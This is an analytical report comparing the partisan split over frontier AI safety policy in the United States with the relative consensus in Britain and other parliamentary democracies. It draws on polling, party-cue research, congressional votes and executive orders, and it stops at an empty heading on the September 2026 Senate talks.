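# Why AI safety policy polarized in the United States but not in parliamentary democracies

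## The contrast to be explained and the rival explanations

AI safety policy is the set of laws, institutions and executive measures through which governments try to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. It includes, for example, requirements to test models before release and state laboratories that check whether a model can help someone build a bioweapon. Policy on jobs, copyright or data centers is not part of it, although the same politicians often discuss these topics together. In the United States, the two main parties worked together on AI safety policy in 2023 and 2024 but have since moved apart. No comparable split has formed so far in Britain and other parliamentary democracies.

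The narrow definition matters because it is easy to mix up different subjects when counting political statements about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for talk of AI and work. Copyright and the protection of creative and media work was the largest topic among the calls for regulation or restriction, at 36 percent. A party that wants novelists to be paid for training data may have no view on whether a company should release a model that can break into a power grid.

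### Two systems of government

In a presidential system, voters elect the head of government separately from the legislature, and a president who loses a vote there stays in office. An American president can also veto a bill, which then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law. In a parliamentary system, the government falls when it loses the support of a majority in the legislature. The governing party can also change the prime minister between elections. Britain's Labour Party did so in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, as ABC News reported in *Andy Burnham to become UK's next prime minister* (2026).

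Party discipline, the extent to which legislators vote as their leaders direct, is usually higher in parliamentary systems because a rebellion there can bring down the rebels' own government. In the United States, the fifty states also write their own AI laws, so many disputes in Congress are about preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter.

### Distance and unity

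Parties polarize on an issue when they take opposed positions on it and each becomes more united. To see why both need measuring, suppose that two parties, Left and Right, with 100 members each, vote on a bill that requires safety tests. The distance between the parties is the difference between their numbers of yes votes. A party's unity is the difference between its yes and no votes, so 100 means complete agreement and 0 means an even split.

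| Situation | Left, yes–no | Right, yes–no | Distance | Unity of Left | Unity of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 95–5 | 85–15 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Both parties split | 55–45 | 45–55 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Polarization | 95–5 | 10–90 | 85 | 90 | 80 |

The distance between the parties is 10 both when there is consensus and when each party is divided internally, so distance alone cannot distinguish the two. It is also hard to tell consensus from polarization by looking only at how united each party is.

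A single yes-or-no vote doesn't show how much the parties overlap across several bills. Suppose there are four safety bills, and the average Left member supports three while the average Right member supports one. If every member matches their party's average, no Left member has the same record as any Right member. But the averages are the same if half of Left supports all four bills and half supports two, while half of Right supports two and half supports none. In that legislature, half of each party supports two bills, and those members could plausibly write a law together.

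Party discipline makes unity scores harder to interpret. British party leaders tell their members how to vote on most government bills, so a party can score close to 100 even if many of its members privately disagree. Congressional leaders have less power to compel votes, so a high score in Congress is better evidence that members agree, or at least that they fear the same voters.

Elite polarization occurs among officeholders, candidates and party leaders, while mass polarization occurs among voters. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. Politicians can split over a question on which their voters largely agree. Voters may later split too, as they form their views from party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands.

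### The contrast

In 2024 the leaders of the House of Representatives appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. But in 2026 NOTUS sorted the public positions of 256 members of Congress for *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, and found nearly 70 percent of the Republicans generally positive toward AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats generally critical. In Britain, a Conservative government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has continued through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. In November 2026 it was briefing Burnham on the risks of AI that improves itself, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

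Both halves of this contrast need qualification. The NOTUS count covers attitudes to AI in general, and its compiler called the method subjective. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the compiler wrote to their offices. Some prominent Republicans want more safety policy. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, mentions Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating AI's "existential risk", and the party's Senate leader, John Thune, who is working with a Democrat on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, quotes a Republican state senator in Texas who objected to a ten-year ban on state AI rules because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, the German Marshall Fund's account of a study tour for members of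 the European Parliament, takes the broader view that American AI debates do not divide neatly along party lines.

The Trump administration did not abandon safety work either. Its AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the American AI safety institute, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks (German Marshall Fund, *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*). In June 2026 the president signed an order that calls on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) counted the order as part of an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. Britain moved away from AI safety in 2025, in line with the new American priorities, and joined the United States in refusing to sign that year's Paris summit statement (Opinio Juris, *The UK's Contribution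 to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025).

Even so, the two countries differ. In terms of the hypothetical vote, there is a clear distance between the American parties, though neither is fully united, while no such distance has yet appeared between the British parties.

### Nine explanations

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff offer a general account of how a new issue turns partisan. They surveyed 129 American state legislators and followed AI bills in the Idaho, Colorado and Illinois legislatures between 2019 and 2022. AI had no settled place in party politics in those years, and people promoting bills could describe the problem in ways that offended neither side. They identify four triggers that can end such a period: rival definitions of the problem, disputes over policy tools, involvement by groups that one party distrusts, and attachment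 of the issue to a field where the parties already hold fixed positions. Attachment matters because of issue ownership, a party's reputation for caring about and handling a given issue. For example, most legislators know which side they are on once a bill about algorithms looks like a bill about criminal justice.

Their cases include only bills that passed and concern uses of AI such as facial recognition and risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, so they apply only loosely to frontier AI. A larger problem is that none of the four triggers is peculiar to the United States. British parties also have reputations to defend and lobbies they dislike. To explain the contrast, one must also show why the triggers took effect in one country and not in others. The first six rows below list the explanations commentators usually give, and the last three list ones they give less often.

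| Explanation | Mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| System of government | A separately elected president gives one party's position a single face. Allies in the legislature follow, opponents resist, and the veto preserves the stalemate. | Presidential democracies elsewhere divide over AI safety no more than parliamentary ones. |
| Party discipline | Leaders who control their members' votes can make deals with the other side and keep a quarrel off the agenda. Where control is weak, individual politicians build careers on the issue. | Highly disciplined parties elsewhere line up against each other on AI safety. |
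| Campaign money and industry alignment | AI companies and investors finance candidates and side with one party. That party takes up their views, and the other turns against them. | The split opened before the money arrived, or the money goes to both parties alike. |
| Chatbot bias | Conservatives come to see "safety" as a cover for left-wing censorship of chatbots and reject rules on catastrophic risk along with it. | Legislators who complain about bias support catastrophic-risk rules as often as their colleagues do. |
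| Partisan media | Outlets with a partisan audience present AI in opposed ways, and politicians respond to what their voters see. | Left and right outlets cover AI safety alike, or diverged only after the politicians had. |
| Race with China | Politicians present AI as a contest with a rival power and safety rules as a handicap in it. | Legislators in other countries talk of the race just as much without dividing. |
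| Government and opposition | Parties in office answer for growth and investment, so they speak well of AI. Parties out of office are free to warn. | Parties keep their positions after trading places. |
| Host country | Strict rules cost most where the leading companies are. Elsewhere safety is cheap to support. | A country with a major AI company stays undivided, or one without any divides. |
| No major bill | Parties show their disagreements when they have to vote. Without a binding bill nobody has to choose. | A binding bill on frontier AI reaches a vote in a parliamentary democracy and the main parties back it together. |

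Members of both American parties point to the presidency. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress", and Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, called the president's leadership critical. Basu expects the deadlock to last until early 2029 whichever party controls Congress, since any meaningful regulation would have to survive a presidential veto. This evidence doesn't distinguish the effect of the office from the effect of the current president, because a president with other views would have sent different cues through the same institution.

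Industry money may narrow the partisan gap over AI in the United States, contrary to the usual assumption. NOTUS lists fundraising as the chief reason Democrats hesitate to turn against AI. The American industry can use super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, while Britain's caps on campaign spending leave far less room for this. The industry's political alliances may instead widen the gap. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that technology companies' visible ties to the Trump administration make them "very easy enemies" for Democrats. Donations and alliances therefore need separate tests.

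The chatbot explanation starts with a change in what "AI safety" meant. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), the phrase first referred to the fear that an advanced AI would turn on humanity. It later also covered biased algorithms and, after ChatGPT, the guardrails that companies added to stop chatbots from producing lies and hate speech. Overzealous guardrails, the kind that produce an all-Black portrait of America's founders, convinced many on the right that the products were "woke", and Elon Musk led an effort to make "safety" mean removing such limits. This dispute was under way by June 2024, but the House task force was at work that same year, so the quarrel over bias was evidently not enough by itself to end cooperation.

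Evidence on the media is thinner at this stage. Jacobson and colleagues cite research on American coverage of facial recognition, which found that left-leaning outlets were more likely to stress the risks, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to stress the security benefits and abuses by foreign authoritarians. Coverage of frontier AI may not follow the same pattern.

Competition with China is a puzzling explanation for polarization, because a common rival ought to bring parties together. Politicians securitize an issue when they present it as a threat to national security so that others treat it as urgent and exempt it from ordinary debate. NOTUS found that Democrats also worry about falling behind China. ArcaMax reported that the race is used to argue for preemption, faster construction and government purchasing, but also for export controls, which restrict business. Among Republicans,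 one of its most common uses is to argue for less regulation. A forum post, *What Washington Says About AGI*, scored members of Congress on how far China drives their views of AI, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to see AI entirely in terms of China. So the race can explain a split only if one party ties it to deregulation and the other does not.

The idea that being in government makes parties friendlier to AI is supported by the broadest data. Chueri and Törnberg compared governing and opposition parties while holding constant the country, the year and the party family, a group of similar parties across countries such as greens or conservatives. Speakers from governing parties more often described AI as an opportunity for work and more often favored investment in it. This finding is only an association, and it comes from speeches about employment.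 Party families also differed from each other more than government did from opposition. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to work, whereas parties of the right spoke mostly of opportunity. Parties in other parliaments could therefore divide over AI along left–right lines, even where they have not divided over safety.

Burnham's telephone calls illustrate the host-country explanation. The Prime Minister's Office reported that he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before his November statement and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind's owner are all American companies, so a British prime minister who presses them for caution puts little of the national economy at risk. But DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which makes Britain a partial host and hard to classify as either a host or a bystander.

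On the missing bill, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Britain's apparent agreement on AI safety may just be untested, since Parliament has not yet voted on a bill.

### Many causes and few countries

No two countries are alike in everything except one suspected cause, so comparing a pair cannot isolate that cause. The United States differs from Britain on nearly every row of the table. It has a president, looser party discipline, super PACs, partisan cable news, most of the leading AI companies and a direct rivalry with China. Any one of these differences fits the outcome, and so do all of them together. If each of the nine causes is either present or absent, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, but even Chueri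 and Törnberg's unusually broad collection covers only 33 countries, many of which resemble one another.

Comparing more countries only partly separates the rival explanations. Gidron, Adams and Horne, in *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, used election surveys from 20 polities between 1996 and 2015. They found that dislike between parties' supporters was more intense where unemployment and income inequality were high, and in countries with majoritarian institutions, which favor large parties and single-party government. The United States is both unequal and majoritarian, so its case alone cannot show which of the two is responsible. Britain is also majoritarian but has a parliamentary system, so its parties should split over AI as the American ones did if majoritarian rules are the cause, but not if the presidency is.

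Comparing the same country before and after a change runs into a similar problem. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, technology executives attended the inauguration, and the new administration soon made victory over China the aim of its AI policy. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these developments, which also reinforce one another. When a president talks about the race with China, he gives his party a cue, friendly outlets repeat the message, and donors reward the politicians who take it up. Britain can't serve as an unaffected comparison case either, since its own policy shifted toward American priorities in 2025.

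Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this problem. Experiments that show a party cue to randomly chosen voters can isolate its effect on voters, but not on legislators. Roll calls record how legislators voted without revealing their motives. Parliamentary speeches cover many countries, but mostly concern questions other than safety. Donation records show when money arrived, but not how a recipient would have voted without it. Climate policy is an older dispute with decades of history in many democracies, but it is only an analogy for AI safety. We can be more confident in an explanation when researchers look for evidence against it in several of these sources and find none, because a flaw that misleads them in one source is unlikely to recur in the others.

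## What surveys and experiments show about voters

American voters are less divided over AI than their representatives in Congress. In polls throughout 2026, majorities of both parties' supporters wanted more regulation. This counts against the idea that politicians split because their voters already had.

How much Republican and Democratic voters agree about AI depends on what pollsters ask. They usually differ little on whether they want rules for AI, but they differ widely on whether they trust whoever would make the rules. A gap has recently opened in how much they worry about AI.

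### Worry

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The shares were nearly equal because two opposing trends happened to cross, not because the parties had reached a settled consensus. Republican concern had fallen from 59 percent in 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and then kept rising.

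Since then Democrats appear to have become the more worried party. Around June 1, 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was much wider in late September, when the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults a similar question and 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans called the pace too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The change of pollster may explain part of the difference. But YouGov also found a wide gap in September when it asked about the seriousness of AI's risks, which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered very serious (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

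If anything, Republican voters seem to have moved toward their leaders on AI. In 2023, they were more worried about AI than Democratic voters were, so the Republican leaders who turned toward deregulation in 2025 were not following voters who had long been relaxed about it. Pew's surveys are too far apart to show whether Republican worry began to fall before Donald Trump returned to office, so this evidence is only suggestive.

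Greater familiarity with AI probably doesn't explain why Republicans worry less about it. *The Politics of AI*, a study based on Gallup's workforce surveys, found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. This gap in use was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education. Some of the gap in worry could likewise reflect differences in age, education or occupation between the parties' supporters.

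Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies that Americans think of most readily. In 2024, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026, and that the gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had also widened. By contrast, the average party gap among the ten best-rated companies fell slightly over the past year, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

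Anthropic's party gap was only one point. Earlier in 2026 the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, so their party gaps may differ more because of their relations with the president than because of the technology.

### Support for rules

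Several polls from 2026 give figures by party on regulation. Two overlapped in February. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* describes Vanderbilt University's survey of 1,032 adults, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* draws on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports on interviews with 1,002 registered voters in May. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates government action on the risks of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters in June, and the Miami Herald reported the results in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* *Trump and AI*, a one-page set of poll results, covers another 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. The most recent figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

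| Poll | Date in 2026 | Position | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Axios | February | Favor regulating AI | 56 | 61 | −5 |
| Fox News, in Balara | May | Rules should put protecting the public before promoting innovation | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| *Trump and AI* | September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald | June | Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 76 | 64 | 12 |
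| Navigator Research | October | Want more regulation of AI | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 |

The smaller gaps could be due to chance. Suppose a poll of a thousand people includes 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, and about 70 percent of each party favor a rule. The standard error for each party is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 350), or about 2.4 points. The standard error of the difference between the parties is √2 times as large, or about 3.5 points. Doubling that gives a 95 percent margin of roughly 7 points, and weighting the sample to match the population usually adds more. A gap of 5, 6 or 7 points in such a poll is therefore compatible with no real difference between the parties, but a gap of 24 points is not.

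Vanderbilt measured support for regulating AI and found Republicans slightly ahead of Democrats. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount, and found Republicans 24 points behind. Because the surveys overlapped in time, the difference probably comes from the wording rather than from events. Annenberg's question is partly about the record of a Republican administration, so Republicans who want strict rules but like the president have a reason to answer "about the right amount".

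Support also doesn't decline steadily from left to right. In the Navigator poll, 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation, a smaller share than in either party. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63 percent of independents supported a review, about the same as Republicans.

Democratic and Republican voters barely differ on some proposals aimed directly at catastrophic risk. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reported a survey of likely voters in which 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted mandatory safety tests before release. In the same survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, and 84 and 83 percent, respectively, thought that companies shouldn't build a system until they can control it. Of the proposals in the polling, these most closely match AI safety policy, but they are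 also the easiest to agree with because their short descriptions mention no downsides.

Voters split by party on international AI rules. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This is an example of a new issue becoming attached to an existing dispute, as Jacobson and colleagues describe, because most voters had views on international cooperation long before they had any on AI. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore start with a partisan disadvantage that domestic testing rules don't have.

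### Trust in the rule-makers

Pew has asked Americans twice how much confidence they have in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly, once in 2024 and once in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give the size of the later survey as 5,119 adults. The party figures, from the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, show the percentage with little or no confidence:

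| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

In 2024, with Joe Biden in office, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government. In 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were 13 points more likely to lack it. The gap between the parties swung by 29 points, while the national share lacking confidence rose by only five. National totals can hide such a reversal. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal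 government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in every year since 2023.

The reversal had happened by March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats then trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. The new administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI but had not yet published its own plan. Since there were few results to judge, many people were probably responding to who was in office.

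Party loyalty may not be the whole explanation. A Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to lose confidence when a president who opposes them takes over. The presidency has changed hands only once since Pew first asked, so the surveys can't separate that judgment from loyalty. A president who went against his party's expectations, such as a Republican who imposed binding tests, would make the two easier to tell apart.

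The difference between wanting rules and trusting the rule-maker also appears within a single poll. In *Trump and AI*, Democrats and Republicans were seven points apart on whether safety matters more than innovation. They were 36 points apart on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 40 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, 42 percent were unsure about his AI policy.

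Annenberg's survey had a similar result. Its researchers asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But respondents still divided heavily by party when the question named two presidential candidates.

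Trust in companies now also differs by party. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans were still the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest decline of any group.

### Unstable answers and untested bills

Four polls in September 2026 produced conflicting results on which party Americans prefer on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed the Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent. At about the same time, AP-NORC found almost a tie, with 23 percent of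 adults trusting the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

Different answer options explain much of the conflict between the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it, and 13 percent did. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party and nearly 20 percent trusted both equally. Many of the people who named a party to Quinnipiac would presumably have chosen one of those answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, while roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. So neither party has clear issue ownership of AI yet.

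People who rarely think about an issue tend to answer survey questions on the spot, so their answers are sensitive to wording and recent news. AI was such an issue until very recently. In December 2025, only 7 percent of Americans named it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, according to Navigator. The share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61 percent. As attention to AI grows, opinions may become firmer but also more partisan, because people who follow a political dispute learn which side their party is on.

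Voters who agree on a general goal for AI can also disagree about a specific bill. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favored careful development of AI, but they were divided over who should oversee it. Twenty-eight percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A preemption bill has to settle this question of oversight.

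The wish to stay ahead of China creates a similar difficulty. In another September survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of adults favored independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 81 percent in the same survey put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. The last two figures add up to 150 percent, so at least half of the respondents must have held both views, which are compatible until a law forces a choice between them.

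Bipartisan agreement on AI safety weakens when a poll makes respondents choose between safety and staying ahead of China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarized a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value staying ahead. Polls that leave out China probably overstate how well bipartisan support for safety rules would survive a campaign against those rules.

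### Voters in other democracies

Comparable party figures from parliamentary democracies are scarce. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens, like American Democrats, were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor limits on chatbot output. The question concerned moderation rather than severe harm, but the result suggests that voters in a parliamentary democracy can divide by party over AI.

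There is therefore no firm basis for saying that British, Canadian or German voters agree with one another about frontier AI more than Americans do. As far as anyone can tell, the countries differ in how divided their politicians are. If voters everywhere turned out to broadly favor safety rules, differences in public opinion could not explain why American politicians split and British ones did not.

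Pew's trust question would be especially useful in Britain, where Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. If voters in every kind of system trust the government more when their own party is in office, Conservative voters should have lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI after that election, and Labour voters should have gained it. If confidence reversed as it did in the United States but voters did not split over the policy itself, that would show that distrust of a government run by the other party is not enough to polarize an issue.

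### Party cues

American voters' agreement on safety rules might not last if their leaders campaigned on opposite sides. Researchers study this with party-cue experiments. They randomly assign people to read either a description of a bill or the same description with the parties' positions added, so any difference in support beyond sampling error comes from the cue.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans support a review of advanced models before release. Suppose a second group is told that Democrats in Congress support a bill requiring such a review and Republicans oppose it. If support in that group is 80 percent among Democrats and 50 percent among Republicans, the party cue has widened the gap from 12 points to 30, even though the group learned nothing new about AI.

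Ma and Miles (2025) used this design in two experiments on a hypothetical American free trade agreement. Support was significantly lower among respondents who learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. An AI safety bill can therefore lose one party's voters because the other party supports it, even if their own party's leaders stay quiet.

Republican voters might also follow a president toward stricter rules. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope studied issues on which Trump had endorsed both liberal and conservative positions. Republicans became more supportive of whichever position they read that he favored. On this evidence, current Republican opinion only loosely limits what a Republican president could do about frontier AI.

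*Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (Tappin, 2022) compared 34 American policy issues and found that the strength of party cues varied substantially between them, so there is no typical effect size to apply to AI. No one appears to have published a party-cue experiment on frontier AI rules. The weak opinions described above are a reason to expect a large effect, but Republican voters currently receive mixed signals because Senators Hawley and Thune want more safety policy than the president does. An experiment that presents the party as united would probably overstate how much its voters would change their opinions in practice.

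Experiments also last only a few minutes, so evidence from real reversals is valuable. In 2010 and 2011, Denmark's center-right government changed course on two major welfare programs, unemployment benefits and early retirement. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) draws on interviews with the same citizens before and after these changes. When a party changed its position, its supporters' opinions moved immediately and substantially toward the new one, even when it contradicted what they had thought before. Denmark is a parliamentary democracy with many parties, so Americans are not the only voters who follow their party's leaders. If British party leaders came to disagree about frontier AI, many of their voters would probably follow them too.

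Americans may react more strongly to the other side's cue than voters elsewhere because affective polarization has grown so much in the United States. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), compared 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. On a 0–100 scale, the average American partisan rated their own side about 27 points above the other in 1978 and about 56 points above it in 2020, the largest increase in the group. The gap shrank in six of the countries, including Britain and Germany. A British Conservative may therefore be less put off by Labour's support for an AI bill than an American Republican is by Democratic support for one, although researchers have yet to test this directly.

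## What votes, bills and executive orders show in the United States

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, neither chamber of Congress held a recorded vote on a standalone bill to test or control frontier AI models. Evidence of how far members divide over AI safety therefore has to come from their public statements, their votes on related questions, stalled bills and executive orders. This evidence points to a disagreement over whether testing should be compulsory. Many politicians in both parties accept that somebody should test advanced models. Democrats more often want a law that requires it, while most Republicans would rather leave it to the companies or to voluntary arrangements with the government.

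### Members' statements

The broadest count of positions in Congress is the June 2026 database by NOTUS, which labels 256 members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. Members usually counted as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as one to protect state AI laws from preemption, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. The compiler then wrote to every member of Congress, obtained ten interviews and 38 written statements, and adjusted the labels.

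Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical, while fewer than 15 percent of each party took the view typical of the other. On the scale used in the earlier example of a vote on safety tests, the Republicans' unity score is therefore at least 55 or so and the Democrats' at least 45, with the parties at least 45 points apart. That distance puts Congress about halfway between the example's consensus, at 10, and its polarization, at 85. Members with mixed views would have to choose a side in a real vote, which could move the figures either way.

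The labels cover AI in general, so a member labeled positive can still support safety rules. The article's example of a positive member is Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who had argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure, but a senator can want both faster permits and mandatory tests for frontier models. The count also omits 279 of the 535 members because there was too little material on them. Members without a public position are probably less committed, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than the half in the database.

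The compiler relabeled about a dozen of the 134 Democrats in the count, or about 9 percent. If they had kept their first label, the share of Democrats counted as critical would have been close to 70 percent, the same as the share of Republicans counted as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. In mid-2026, then, many Democrats did not want their party to be known as opposing AI, while Republicans were happy to be known for supporting it.

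### The moratorium votes

In the best-known congressional vote on AI regulation, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove a ten-year moratorium on most state and local AI rules from a large tax and spending bill. House Republicans had added the moratorium in May, and the bill had passed the House 215 to 214 without any Democratic support.

The House passed the clause on party lines, and within six weeks the Senate removed it almost unanimously. Neither vote is a good measure of what members thought of it. House Republicans were voting on the president's tax cuts. By the time senators voted, the moratorium was unpopular and clearly going to fail, so they had little to gain by defending it. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, its champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Cruz was still interested in a moratorium that autumn, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*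 (2025), and had proposed a "sandbox" bill to free AI companies from some federal rules.

The 99–1 vote shows that Republican senators were unwilling to take political risks for preemption when it came with no federal rules in exchange. But the vote concerned who should regulate AI, not how strictly, so a Republican who wanted Texas to keep its own child-protection law could vote that way without having a view on bioweapons or rogue agents.

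Congress also agrees readily when an AI bill addresses a harm with an obvious victim and culprit. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. However, the act falls outside AI safety policy as this report defines it.

### From a required report to a voluntary review

Presidents have changed federal AI safety policy more than Congress has. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model available at the time had been trained with that many operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

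Biden imposed the mandatory reporting rule by executive order. Republicans in Congress had never voted for it, so they could reject it without reversing themselves. In July 2024, while the bipartisan House task force was still working on its recommendations, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Donald Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The party had therefore officially committed to repeal six months before Trump returned to office, although he was already its candidate and dominant figure.

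Apart from an order against "woke AI", the administration used executive orders on AI mainly to try to preempt state laws. Republican leaders failed in late 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this was a much weaker tool than the statute Congress had declined to pass. The failure in Congress also shows that congressional Republicans do not always deliver what the president wants on AI.

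The June 2026 order brought back part of what Trump had revoked. The two presidents' policies are closer than their language suggests, since both have federal officials examining the most capable models. The remaining difference is that participation is voluntary for companies under Trump's order.

Trump did not soften his public statements to match. In September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail the technology needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

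### The Senate talks of September 2026

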